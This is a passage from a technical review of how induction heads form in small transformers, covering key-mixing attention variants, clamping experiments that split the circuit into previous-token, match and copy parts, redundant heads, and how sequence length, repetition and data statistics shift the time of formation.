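The smeared model slightly preferred the recent block, while the two-layer model assigned it almost no probability. Two of the smeared model's heads copied the letter five places back, a rule that uses position, needs no matching, and is always right when the block has six letters. Other heads lowered the odds of the last few letters. This is useful when a model has nearly as many heads as a block has letters, but probably less useful in a language model.

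The replication supports the claim that smearing can replace a second layer on a copying task, but it is weak evidence about induction heads because fixed-length blocks allow a positional solution. It also shows that a smeared model with the same loss as a two-layer model may have learned a different rule. Using smeared keys to change when induction appears therefore also partly changes which mechanism forms.

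### Later designs that mix neighbouring tokens

Two Qualcomm preprints from 2026 return to the idea with a different mixture. Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, replaces each query and key with itself plus a multiple of its change since the previous position. For keys, this gives

$$\hat{k}_j = k_j + \gamma\,(k_j - k_{j-1}) = (1+\gamma)\,k_j - \gamma\,k_{j-1}$$

where the experimenter sets the strength $\gamma$ before training. The main difference from smeared keys is the minus sign. A one-layer model with this change scored 83.4% on a task of recalling associated tokens, against 1.2%, or chance, for ordinary attention.

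The paper's explanation of why this works looks wrong, however. It attributes the effect to a term that is large when the current and attended tokens match and the tokens before them also match. In "A B … A", that term would direct attention to the earlier A, not to B. The useful term, also in the formula, is large when the current token matches the token before the attended one, and it needs only the keys to be mixed.

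Maitra and colleagues tested this directly in the later preprint. They trained small models on a task with 14 candidate positions, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.071, and varied only what the heads mixed. They ran each design with three seeds and 3,000 training steps. For designs with an adjustable strength, the table gives the best accuracy over several settings, which somewhat overstates their performance.

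| Design | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, one layer | 0.033 |
| Queries mixed with the previous position, keys left alone | 0.033 |
| Keys mixed, queries left alone | 0.949 |
| Queries and keys mixed equally | 0.811 |
| Previous position added instead of subtracted | 0.428 |
| Mixing weights learned in training | 1.000 |
| Ordinary attention, two layers | 0.036 |

Mixing the queries gives a head as much information about a neighbouring token as mixing the keys does, but in the wrong place. It had no effect, which suggests that extra context alone doesn't help. The model with learned weights ended up with almost pure subtraction for the keys and barely changed the queries, so it arrived at the key-only design through training. Maitra and colleagues report that they had wrongly predicted it would mix both. The ordinary models scored below chance, probably because their heads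 attended to the earlier A, which is never the answer.

The design that adds the previous position is the closest to smeared keys, and it did much worse than subtraction. The orthogonal example suggests why. If the head subtracts the previous key in full, B's key becomes B minus A, and the earlier A's key becomes A minus whatever came before it. A query that points away from A scores +1 at B and −1 at the earlier A. Smeared keys can give scores of only 0.9 and 0.1 when $s$ is 0.1, so the two positions are harder to tell apart. The comparison isn't exact, because the additive design's strength is fixed before training, whereas each smeared head learns its own.

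Two ordinary layers can express induction, yet the model in the last row of the table failed to learn it, and failed again after 9,000 steps (0.024). The training conditions were therefore a poor test of ordinary attention, and the gap between 0.036 and 0.949 is weak evidence of how much mixing helps a model that is learning normally.

Maitra and colleagues measured when induction formed in a 12-layer model with 91 million parameters. At $\gamma = 0.8$, it formed in all three seeds, after 717 training steps on average. With ordinary attention, it formed in two of three seeds, after a mean of 2,700 steps. If that mean leaves out the run in which induction never formed, it understates the delay. However, 0.8 was the best setting in a sweep, so some of its advantage may be due to chance.

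Stronger mixing, with $\gamma$ above about 0.9, instead prevented induction from forming at the same learning rate. When Maitra and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of nine at $\gamma = 1$, induction formed in two of three seeds. The architecture could therefore express the circuit, but the original training settings kept the model from learning it.

The speed-up also disappears when ordinary attention learns quickly. On a version of the task with randomised offsets, small ordinary models reached 0.99 accuracy in 500 steps, and the best mixing strength was zero at every depth the team tried. Maitra and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a gain at the scale of language models. Their results support the view that a key with information about the preceding token is what a one-layer model lacks, but they don't show how much in-context learning in ordinary text depends on such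 keys.

### Removing the copying weights

All these designs change where a head attends. The LessWrong post *1 layer induction heads and some research* also describes a language model without separate value and output matrices, the weights that determine what a head copies. This model has to pass its keys forward as the content. After 3.6 billion tokens of training, its induction "bump" was about the same as an ordinary model's (2.72 against 2.82), and its copying accuracy was higher (0.556 against 0.195). It was worse at predicting text in general, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 26.7 against 24.7. The post gives one run of each model, with slightly different parameter counts, so the copying gain may not replicate. Still, removing the value and output matrices didn't prevent induction, probably because the keys carried the content instead.

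## Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Clamping can supply any step of the induction circuit without changing the architecture, whereas smeared keys supply two steps by changing it. The experimenter sets chosen activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, to prescribed values throughout training while the rest of the network learns as usual. Singh and colleagues developed the method to find out why induction heads form so abruptly. They compare it to optogenetics, which lets neuroscientists switch particular neurons on and off with light. If a network learns much faster when it doesn't have to learn a certain part of the circuit, then learning that part was limiting its speed.

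### A task that needs induction

They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with eight heads per layer, on sequences of five items: an image, its label, another image, its label, and a query image that repeats one of the first two. With letters for images and digits for labels, a sequence looks like "A 0 B 1 A", and the right answer is 0. The images are handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, and a separate, frozen image-recognition network turned each one into a vector for the transformer. The main experiments use 50 characters (the "classes"), one drawing of each, and 5 labels.

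The labels are reshuffled for every sequence, so the network can't memorise which label belongs to which character. It has to find the earlier copy of the query and repeat what came after it, which is the induction rule. Only the answer to the query counts towards the loss. Singh and colleagues trained on 1,225 pairs of characters and 8 of the 10 pairs of labels, keeping the other 2 for testing. Each combination can be arranged in 8 ways, which gives 1,225 × 8 × 8 = 78,400 training sequences. A standard run of a million sequences, repeats included, took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

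The loss first plateaued at about 0.69 nats, the natural logarithm of 2. On this plateau the network gave equal probability to the two labels in the sequence and ruled out the other three, so it was right half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for random guessing. The loss then dropped almost to zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network also did well on characters and label pairs it had never seen, so it had learned a general rule.

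The team tracked individual heads by their induction strength, which they define as the attention from the query to the correct label minus the attention to the wrong label. It runs from −1 to 1, and a head that attends equally to both labels scores 0, so its values aren't comparable with prefix-matching scores. All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction strength as the loss fell. Head 3 was the earliest and the strongest.

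### How a clamp works

An ordinary network in code returns only its output. The version that Singh and colleagues wrote can also return every intermediate activation, and it accepts two further inputs of the same shape: a cache of replacement values and a mask that marks which activations to replace. For an activation $h$ with cached value $c$ and mask $m$ (1 for "replace", 0 for "leave alone"), later layers receive

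$$\tilde h = m\,c + (1-m)\,h$$

The gradient that flows back through $h$ is also multiplied by $(1-m)$. Where the mask is 1, the weights upstream of $h$ receive no gradient through it, while weights downstream of the clamp train as usual. Ablating a head throughout training is the special case in which $c$ is zero and the mask covers the head's output.

The cached value can be a constant, or it can come from an earlier pass of the network over the same sequence. One of the clamps described below feeds the second layer an idealised input, stores the attention patterns the layer computes, and uses them in a second pass. The second layer can learn to match queries to keys only if gradients flow back through the stored patterns. The code allows this, which is the main difference between clamping and the ablations researchers run on finished models.

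A simpler way to supply a finished part would be to copy its weights from a trained network and freeze them. Singh and colleagues tried this and found that the result depends on which network supplies the weights. Suppose a previous-token head writes "the token before me was A" into the residual stream as a vector $u$, and the next layer's key matrix turns it into a key $W_K u$. Now rotate what the head writes by some rotation $R$, and rotate the key matrix to compensate:

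$$(W_K R^\top)(R\,u) = W_K u$$

The two circuits work equally well, and a network's random initial weights determine which one it learns. A frozen first layer that writes $Ru$ therefore performs its function perfectly but is of little immediate use to a second layer whose initial weights read from somewhere else.

They checked this with three networks that started from different random weights and all formed induction circuits. They froze each network's trained first layer and trained a new second layer on top of it, always starting from the first network's initial weights. All three frozen layers attended to the previous token and copied it, but the second layer learned much faster on top of the first network's frozen layer, which had grown from the same initial weights. Testing only that layer would have led them to overestimate how much a previous-token head speeds up learning. They therefore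 clamped activations, which they could specify without reference to any particular network.

### Why a product of parts produces a plateau

To interpret the loss curves, Singh and colleagues use a small mathematical model in which three vectors have to be right at the same time, because only their product counts. Single numbers show the same behaviour. Let the loss be

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

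and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1. In gradient descent with very small steps, each number changes at a rate that depends on the other two:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

At the start $bc$ is 0.01, so $a$ barely moves, and the same holds for $b$ and $c$. As they grow, each speeds up the others. Clamping $c$ at 1 changes the rate for $a$ to $b(1-ab)$, and clamping both $b$ and $c$ leaves $1-a$, with nothing to wait for. The free numbers stay equal to each other, so the time they take to get from 0.1 to 0.9 is an integral over one variable:

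$$\int_{0.1}^{0.9}\frac{dx}{x^2(1-x^3)} \approx 9.5, \qquad \int_{0.1}^{0.9}\frac{dx}{x(1-x^2)} \approx 3.0, \qquad \int_{0.1}^{0.9}\frac{dx}{1-x} \approx 2.2$$

The table shows the loss along the way.

| Time | Nothing clamped | $c$ clamped at 1 | $b$ and $c$ clamped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.433 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.208 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
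| 5 | 0.492 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.400 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.170 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.004 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

With nothing clamped, the loss has fallen by less than 2% at time 5, but it is almost zero by time 10. With two numbers clamped, it falls exponentially from the start. Clamping one of the three numbers removes most of the training time (6.5 units), and clamping a second removes only 0.8 more. These reductions depend on how small the numbers are at first. If they start at 0.01, the times become about 99.5 with none clamped, 5.3 with one and 2.3 with two.

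The loss plateaus because the point where all three numbers are zero is a saddle, where the slope is zero in every direction but the loss is not at a minimum. A small step $\varepsilon$ in all three numbers lowers the loss by about $\varepsilon^3$, and flipping the sign of one of them raises it by the same amount. With two numbers, the loss falls by about $\varepsilon^2$, which is a hundred times more when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. Singh and colleagues prove the general version for vectors and point out that the saddle gets harder to leave as the number of parts grows.

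If a plateau and a sudden drop remain after a clamp, the steps still being learned probably contain at least two parts that each learn slowly until the other improves. If the curve is a smooth exponential, the remaining steps probably form a single part. This inference can fail, because two parts that start out partly learned would also give a curve without a plateau. In the two-number case, the loss falls fastest when the numbers are at about 0.58.

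### Five steps and five clamps

Singh and colleagues break the induction circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right subspaces of the stream. They call this routing.
4. The head matches the query to the key that carries the same identity.
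5. It copies the value to the output.

They then trained the network with different steps supplied. In all these runs, head 3 was the only active head in the second layer, because one head was enough to produce a phase change and kept the circuit simple.

| Steps supplied | What the clamp does | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Plateau, then a drop that lasts about 200,000 iterations |
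| 1 | Makes one first-layer head attend only to the previous token | Plateau and drop, much as before |
| 1 and 2 | Gives the second layer perfect previous-token information for its queries and keys | Plateau, then a sharper drop of about 75,000 |
| 1, 2, 4 and the query and key routing in 3 | Makes head 3 attend only to the correct label | Smooth exponential |
| 5 and the value routing in 3 | Turns head 3's attention scores for the two labels directly into the network's answer | Small plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 |
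| 1, 2, 5 and the value routing in 3 | Combines the previous-token clamp and the copying clamp | Closer to exponential |

The iteration counts measure how long the drop lasted, not when it began. They probably count sequences rather than weight updates. A standard run covered a million sequences in batches of 32, which is only about 31,000 updates, so the unclamped drop could not have lasted 200,000 updates. If the counts are sequences, it lasted about 6,000 updates.

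A network given the previous-token attention pattern from the start of training still went through a phase change of the usual shape. This is surprising because researchers often track the pattern as an early sign of a coming induction circuit. The team repeated the test with different sets of first-layer heads and saw small shifts in timing in either direction, except when they clamped all eight heads, which slowed learning severely. They suspect that some first-layer heads normally help with copying and couldn't do so while clamped to the previous token.

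Supplying the content as well as the attention made a large difference. The clamp for steps 1 and 2 uses the two passes described earlier. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the second layer first receives "A A 0 B A", in which the first item and the query are unchanged and each of the three items between them is replaced by the item before it. The layer computes its attention pattern from this input, then in the second pass applies that pattern to values from the original sequence. In a real circuit, one vector contains both the token's own identity and the previous token's identity, and the second layer has to learn to separate them. The clamp supplies them separately, which also makes routing easier, and some of the speed-up from 200,000 to 75,000 may come from that.

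The copying clamp also sets the scores for the three labels that don't appear in the sequence to minus a billion, which rules them out. The network therefore doesn't have to learn that the answer is one of the two labels it has just read, which an ordinary network learns before it reaches the plateau. This doesn't affect the main comparison, which is whether a plateau remains.

### Previous-token, match and copy subcircuits

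When the clamp supplied everything except copying, the curve was smooth, so copying behaves like one part. When it supplied only copying, a plateau and a drop remained, so the matching side must contain at least two parts. Adding the previous-token steps to the copying clamp removed most of what was left. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits, each learned smoothly by itself, produce the phase change together:

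- the previous-token subcircuit (steps 1 and 2),
- the match subcircuit (the query and key routing in step 3, and step 4),
- the copy subcircuit (the value routing in step 3, and step 5).

The evidence is strongest for copying, whose own curve is plainly exponential. The match subcircuit's curve is only "more exponential", a judgement by eye. None of the five clamps leaves the previous-token subcircuit to form alone, so its smoothness is inferred from what happened when the team supplied that subcircuit. An experiment that supplied matching and copying while the first layer learned would fill the gap, but it is hard to see how to supply a match without also supplying the information being matched.

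Copying was the unexpected item on the list, because earlier work had treated it as easy and concentrated on how a head finds the right token. To test copying in the trained network, Singh and colleagues took the second-layer heads one at a time, switched off the others, and gave the remaining head a perfect attention pattern. Most heads became more accurate but were still far from perfect. Head 3 was the exception, with only 58 wrong answers in 78,400.

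Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found the same division through theoretical analysis in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They simplified a two-layer model until 19 numbers described all its learning, and found that three of them (attend to the previous item, match, output the label) make up the induction head. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), still uses the clamping result to explain the phase change, but describes the three subcircuits as independent. They are independent only in the sense that a network can learn one when it already has the others. In an ordinary run, learning each one depends on the others, which is why there is a plateau.

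### Clamping compared with measuring snapshots

A very similar procedure takes less compute. An experimenter can train a network normally, save snapshots, and replace one part of each snapshot with a perfect version to see how good the remaining parts are at that moment. Measures of this kind are called progress measures. Unlike with clamping, the remaining parts trained in a network where the perfected part was still missing.

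This matters a great deal in the toy model. At time 5 of the unclamped run, $a$ has reached only 0.2. Setting $b$ and $c$ to 1 in that snapshot gives a loss of 0.32, and this measure later has its own plateau and drop. If $b$ and $c$ are instead fixed at 1 from the start of training, the loss at time 5 is about 0.00002. The snapshot measure shows how far $a$ has progressed while $b$ and $c$ held it back, whereas the clamped run shows how fast $a$ can be learned.

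Singh and colleagues found the same contrast in the transformer. They gave each snapshot of the ordinary run a perfect induction pattern and computed the loss, which should isolate copying. This loss dropped suddenly, as if copying itself had interacting parts, but in the clamped run the model learned copying smoothly. The snapshot measure did correctly show that copying is quicker to learn than the steps that remain when only previous-token attention is supplied.

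Progress measures need only saved models, so they work where nobody outside a company can repeat the training. The team estimates that a step of clamped training takes about three times as much compute as the same step of a snapshot measure, because it computes gradients as well as outputs. But clamped networks learn in fewer steps, so clamped training may take less compute overall.

### Redundant heads

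All eight second-layer heads had learned some induction. The usual way to test whether a network needs a head is to remove it after training. Removing any head except head 3 made almost no difference, and removing head 3 lowered performance by one or two percentage points. Taken at face value, these results suggest that seven of the heads contribute nothing and head 3 contributes little.

The opposite test is to remove every second-layer head but one. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, with 1,553 wrong answers. Head 2 alone reached 75%, far above the 50% expected from choosing between the two labels at random. The seven other heads together, without head 3, also reached about 98%. When the team switched heads on one after another in order of strength, the loss fell with each addition. The heads evidently do the same job in parallel and their effects add up, so when one is removed, the others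 can make up for its loss. An experimenter who removed only one head at a time would have dismissed heads that can solve much of the task.

Networks with a single working second-layer head still learned the task, but later. Singh and colleagues trained one such network for each of the eight heads, starting from the same initial weights. Head 3 learned fastest on its own, which may be why it emerged first in the full network. Adding just one more head to head 3 brought the loss curve close to that of all eight. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but weren't needed to solve the task. In a blocking experiment, disabling the strongest induction head will mainly delay onset, because another head can take over.

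The order in which the heads learned alone differs from the order in which they emerged together. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest to learn by itself. One possible explanation is that later heads form to correct errors that earlier ones leave behind. Singh and colleagues found mixed evidence for this and leave the question open. Head 3 made relatively more copying mistakes on two of the five labels, and heads 1 and 5 copied those labels almost without error, which supports the explanation. But on the sequences that head 3 got wrong, the other heads tended to do worse than their own average, which suggests that those sequences are simply hard.

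The first layer shows the same redundancy. Three of its heads (1, 2 and 5) attend to the previous token. Removing them one at a time suggested that only head 2 mattered, but when the team kept a single head in each layer, they found several working routes. First-layer head 1 could supply second-layer head 3, first-layer head 2 could supply second-layer heads 1, 2 and 3, and first-layer head 5 could supply second-layer heads 1 and 3. The best single route, from first-layer head 2 to second-layer head 3, reached 90%. These tests kept the second layer's values intact, so they measure only how the first layer guides attention. One previous-token head feeding one induction head is therefore just one of many overlapping routes through this network.

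Removing groups of first-layer heads from the trained network showed that the other five heads in that layer matter for copying. The experiments used Olsson and colleagues' pattern-preserving ablation and a counterpart that restores the second layer's values instead of its attention patterns.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with second-layer patterns restored | Accuracy with second-layer values restored |
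|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (1, 2 and 5) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

Removing the previous-token heads does harm only through the attention patterns, and removing the others does harm only through the values. So the value that an induction head copies here includes both the label's own identity and something that other first-layer heads have added. Olsson and colleagues put much less weight on this kind of interaction. Surprisingly, with patterns restored, losing five heads is worse than losing all eight. This is probably because previous-token heads also write into the values and disturb the copying when the heads that normally help it are missing, an explanation Singh and colleagues suggest for a related result.

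### More classes slow matching, more labels slow copying

Separating the subcircuits let Singh and colleagues investigate why some data make induction heads form later. They increased the number of classes in one set of runs and the number of labels in another. Both changes delayed the phase change in ordinary training, but for different reasons that can't be seen in the loss curves.

They then repeated the training with two subcircuits supplied and the third left to learn. Adding classes made the match subcircuit slower to learn but didn't affect copying. Adding labels made copying much slower to learn but didn't affect matching. This is roughly what one would expect, since the head has to tell more keys apart when there are more classes and reproduce more outputs when there are more labels.

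Both changes also enlarge the training set, because the number of different sequences is $1.6\,C(C-1)L(L-1)$ for $C$ classes and $L$ labels. Doubling the labels from 5 to 10 multiplies that number by 4.5. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two changes slowed different parts.

When the team supplied only the previous-token subcircuit and let matching and copying develop together, more classes and more labels both caused delays again. Dividing the induction head into matching and copying shows which kind of data diversity affects which part, whereas treating it as a single unit would suggest only that it is sensitive to diversity in general.

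They repeated the work on five sets of initial weights. The three subcircuits appeared in all of them. The class and label results held in most, though in some ordinary runs the network learned with 15 labels as quickly as with 10. They also suggest that language models with larger vocabularies might form induction heads later, because there are more tokens to copy. They did not test this, and their experiments used only a handful of labels, while a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Many other properties of the training data also shift the onset, and the next section covers those.

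### What a perfect part can't show

All the clamps in the main series give the network a perfect version of a component. They measure how much faster the network learns when it doesn't have to learn that component, and so identify which components limit the speed of learning. They don't show what would happen if a component were blocked. A network that couldn't form previous-token heads might solve the task another way, learn it much later, or fail to learn it.

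In a supplementary experiment, Singh and colleagues clamped a single second-layer head to an imperfect pattern and left the other seven heads free. At an induction strength of 0.4, for example, the head put 0.7 of its attention on the correct label and 0.3 on the wrong one. As they lowered the strength towards zero, the smooth exponential curve became slower and then turned back into the usual plateau and drop, because the network learned with the other heads instead of the useless one.

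Lowering it further to −1, so that the head attended only to the wrong label, made the curve exponential again. The network had learned to copy both labels from the sequence and then subtract the one this head attended to. This resembles the heads in large models that match prefixes well but lower the odds of the token they attend to. Forcing attention away from the right token may therefore not block induction, because in a task with two candidates, reliable attention to the wrong one also identifies the right one.

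Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, deliberately weakened part of a network, though not an induction circuit. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list, a task that also has a long loss plateau followed by a sudden drop. From a chosen step onwards, they multiplied the attention weights at the correct positions by a constant. A factor of 10 made the network learn sooner. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 kept it on the plateau much longer, but it still learned the task eventually. Freezing the attention and embedding weights at their final values removed the plateau, but supplying the trained MLP, or the trained embeddings alone, did not. Attention was the bottleneck in this task, as matching and previous-token information were part of the bottleneck in Singh and colleagues' task. But weakening attention only delayed learning,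 which doesn't show whether the network could learn the task without it.

The clamping framework has had one substantial follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), which used 12,800 classes with 20 drawings of each. On sequences with shuffled labels, where induction is the only way to answer, a network trained from scratch stayed on the plateau for a long time. It learned quickly when given the second layer and output weights of a network trained on data where each character always had the same label. That other network had learned a different strategy, in which it identified the query, retrieved its usual label, and attended to that label in the sequence. Its second layer could still be reused for induction because both strategies end by attending to a label and copying it.

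When the second layer came from networks trained on data where induction could never help, it also had to come from the right stage of training. It enabled induction only if the team took it from between about 10 and 32 million training sequences. Earlier, it had not learned enough, and later it had probably become too specialised. The 2025 experiments supplied weights, which the 2024 work had found to be sensitive to initial conditions. If the clamped network started from the same random weights as the network that supplied its second layer, the speed-up could come partly from how well the layers fit together. Good fit is unlikely to be the full explanation, because layers taken from outside the window did not enable induction.

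The task limits how far these results apply to language models. Its sequences have five items in fixed positions, with the labels always second and fourth, so a network can identify the labels by position alone. The model has no MLPs, and induction is the only ability it can show, so the experimenters could not compare the onset of induction with the appearance of a later ability, such as answering few-shot questions in text. The results therefore show which parts of the circuit delay its formation, but they don't test whether induction heads must form before other kinds of in-context learning can appear.

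Applying the method to ordinary text would take more than computing power. In the image task, the experimenter knows the correct label for every sequence and can specify the perfect attention pattern. In natural text, the induction rule gives a target only where a token has occurred before. If the token has occurred several times with different successors, the rule gives several targets, and the experimenter would have to specify how the head should divide its attention among them.

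## How the training data set the time of formation

The clamping experiments supplied parts of the induction circuit without changing the training data. The studies in this section train ordinary networks and vary the data instead. Most use small artificial tasks, where an experimenter can change one property at a time. One group tested several of the same properties on web text, and its result on sequence length seems to contradict the other studies.

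### Three quantities that form the head

Muşat and colleagues worked out mathematically how sequence length affects when induction heads form. Their model has two layers with one attention head each, and a linear output layer. It reads $N$ pairs, each an item followed by its label, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors, so there is nothing to memorise. Each item also carries a random position tag, and its label carries a fixed rearrangement of that tag, which lets the first layer learn to link the two.

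The analysis assumes that all weights start at zero and that every update averages over all possible data. Rotating all the items and labels together gives an equally likely dataset, so an update can't favour any particular direction. Each block of the weight matrices is therefore always a combination of two fixed patterns, so 19 numbers describe the whole model throughout training, however many weights it has.

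Only the three parameters that make up the induction head grew large: $\alpha$ for attending to the previous item, $\beta$ for matching the query to it, and $\gamma$ for outputting the label. When Muşat and colleagues trained the model again with only these three free to change, the induction head emerged at about the same time or slightly earlier. So nothing else in this small model helps the head to form, though this may not hold in larger networks. In Singh and colleagues' network, for instance, first-layer heads helped with copying.

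With three quantities left, they could prove how long each takes to pass one half:

$$T_\gamma < T_\beta < T_\alpha, \qquad T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to" when $N$ is large, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time until the induction head is complete. The paper's simulations followed the same curve.

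The delay arises because untrained heads spread their attention evenly. At first the second layer returns an average of the whole context, and the right label makes up only about $1/(2N)$ of it. Learning to output this average lowers the loss a little, so $\gamma$ grows first, at a rate proportional to $1/N$.

The signal for $\beta$ is weaker still. An untrained first layer gives each position an average of everything up to that point. In "A 1 B 2 C 3", A makes up one half of the average at label 1, one quarter at label 2, and one sixth at label 3. A query for A therefore matches label 1 slightly better than the others, which is enough for the second layer to start learning. This advantage shrinks as the context grows, and so does the share of the right label in the second layer's output. The two effects multiply, so $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ has grown,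 the first layer gets a strong signal and $\alpha$ grows quickly.

The proof also assumes that all the inputs are orthogonal to one another and that the query is always about the last pair.

### Sequence length and repetition in artificial tasks

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a more general question: why does a network take so long to learn to attend to just a few tokens? In their simplest task, the model reads $T$ random vectors of dimension $d$ and has to output a fixed linear transformation of the last one. It has to learn both the transformation and where to attend. At the start, it gives the last vector only $1/T$ of its attention, so it learns the transformation slowly. Attention itself gets no signal until the transformation has begun to form, because until then it makes no difference which vector the model reads. After that,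 each speeds up the other. The time needed to reduce the loss by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ is

$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\big)$$

so the plateau lasts a little more than twice as long when the sequence is twice as long.

Zucchet and colleagues added repetition in two ways, the first of which was to have the relevant vector appear $B$ times in the same sequence. The model then behaves as if the sequence had length $T/B$ instead of $T$, because untrained attention gives the relevant vector $B$ times as much weight. Muşat and colleagues had suggested, but not tested, that clustered items might help by shortening the effective context.

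In the second, the relevant vector is the same special vector in a fraction $p$ of all sequences. The model quickly learns the transformation for that vector, which is enough to start focusing its attention, and better attention then helps it learn the rest. The plateau shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$. With $d = 64$, a special vector in half the sequences cuts the plateau to about a quarter of its length. The speed-up also appears on test sequences without the special vector.

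The next task requires induction. A small transformer reads pairs of tokens, such as "X Q Z Y", and then a query such as "Z", and has to answer "Y". The time until accuracy reached 5% followed a power law closely:

$$t = 0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{\,0.79}\; N_{\text{pairs}}^{\,2.25}$$

Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the time by 4.8, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 1.7. The vocabulary effect fits with the delays from extra classes and labels in Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments. The exponent of 2.25 for the number of pairs is close to the 2 that Muşat and colleagues proved. The two groups give similar explanations for the exponent, though Zucchet and colleagues offer theirs only as a hypothesis. The circuit needs two attention patterns, and a longer context dilutes the signal for both.

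The 5% threshold is a weakness because a model that has only learned to guess one of the answers in the context gets $1/N_{\text{pairs}}$ right, which is more than 5% when there are fewer than 20 pairs. With few pairs, the measured time may therefore be when the model learns to guess this way, rather than when the induction head forms. This would make the formation time seem to grow faster with length than it does.

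Repeating the query's pair within the context made the model learn up to four times as fast. Asking about two favoured tokens more often than others made it learn about twice as fast. Zucchet and colleagues measured both effects on test data without repetition. With too much repetition, however, some models learned to choose the most frequent value in the context. This rule works when the query appears there at least twice, but fails on ordinary sequences. A few of these models began to recover late in training, probably because some training sequences still had no repeats.

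### A simpler rule that forms first

The network had little else to learn in these tasks, but many simpler rules also help predict real text, and learning one of them may delay the induction head. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, tested this with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before. Every training sequence came from a new chain with its own random probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence. Most experiments used two or three symbols.

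The best strategy is to count what followed each earlier occurrence of the current symbol. If symbol $i$ has appeared $N_i$ times with a successor, and $j$ followed it $c_{ij}$ times, the estimate with $k$ symbols is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

A head that does this is an induction head that attends to every token that followed an earlier copy of the current one and averages over these matches. A simpler strategy is to count how often each symbol appears and ignore the order. The two strategies can give different predictions. In the sequence 1 2 1 2 1 1 2 1, five of the eight symbols are 1s, so the simple count makes another 1 more likely. But three of the four earlier 1s were followed by a 2, so the formula gives 2 a probability of 4/6.

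Two-layer transformers first gave every symbol equal probability, then predicted each symbol according to how often it had appeared in the sequence. They improved only slightly for a long time, until the loss dropped quickly as they switched to counting which symbols had followed the current one. One-layer models never made this switch. On sequences where the next symbol depends on the previous two, the models went through four stages, using progressively longer pieces of history.

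Edelman and colleagues asked whether learning the simple count first helps a model or holds it back. They built a range of training distributions, from chains in which the simple count is the best strategy to chains in which it is no better than guessing. For example, a two-symbol chain that is equally likely to repeat either symbol spends half its time on each in the long run, so the totals are almost useless for predicting the next symbol. They tested every model on the original mixture of chains. The models whose training data made the simple count useless learned much faster and skipped the long plateau.

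Their analysis of a simplified model suggests why. At the start, the gradient pushes the first layer to attend to the current token and gives it almost no signal about the previous token. The second layer receives a useful signal, which makes each symbol match itself about four times as strongly as it matches the other symbol. If the second layer learns too slowly, the first layer ends up attending to the current token and the second matches everything equally, so the model computes the simple count. On the data where that count is useless, the gradient pushes the first layer less strongly towards the current token.

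The analysis also predicts that the first layer will briefly favour looking back three, five or seven tokens as well as one, although only looking back one helps. Real transformers showed the same pattern shortly before the loss dropped, which suggests that the simplified model reflects part of how they learn.

Edelman and colleagues conclude only that the simple solution may delay the induction head. This caution seems right, because changing the chains removes the simple solution but may also make the remaining pattern easier to learn. An experimenter could separate these two effects by keeping the original chains and giving the network the simple count from the start, as in clamping. If the induction head still formed late, the time spent learning the simple count would not be the cause of the delay.

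### Memorising instead of copying

In classification tasks, a network can take a different shortcut if a character always has the same label, by storing the label in its weights and ignoring the context. Gautam Reddy's paper *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task* (2024) and an earlier study of image classification by Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) examined which data favour storing labels and which favour using the context.

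Chan and colleagues found that three properties of the training data favoured using the context over memorising: examples of the same class appearing close together, variation within a class, and class labels that changed between sequences. Making some classes much more frequent than others, as some words are in natural language, was the only change that produced both strong memorising and strong use of context. Reddy treated the first property, often called burstiness, as a continuous quantity, and also found that skewed frequencies matter. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that burstiness favours using the context because it makes the induction head form earlier. This is plausible because both solutions reduce the same loss, so whichever forms first leaves less for the other to reduce. But the two solutions don't only compete, because Singh and colleagues' 2025 experiments showed that a network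 can reuse part of a memorising solution for induction.

Reddy also described an induction head with three numbers, writing down the attention scores directly instead of training a network to produce them. According to Muşat and colleagues, these three numbers correspond exactly to their $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so their analysis explains how gradient descent could arrive at Reddy's model.

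### Predicting onset in web text

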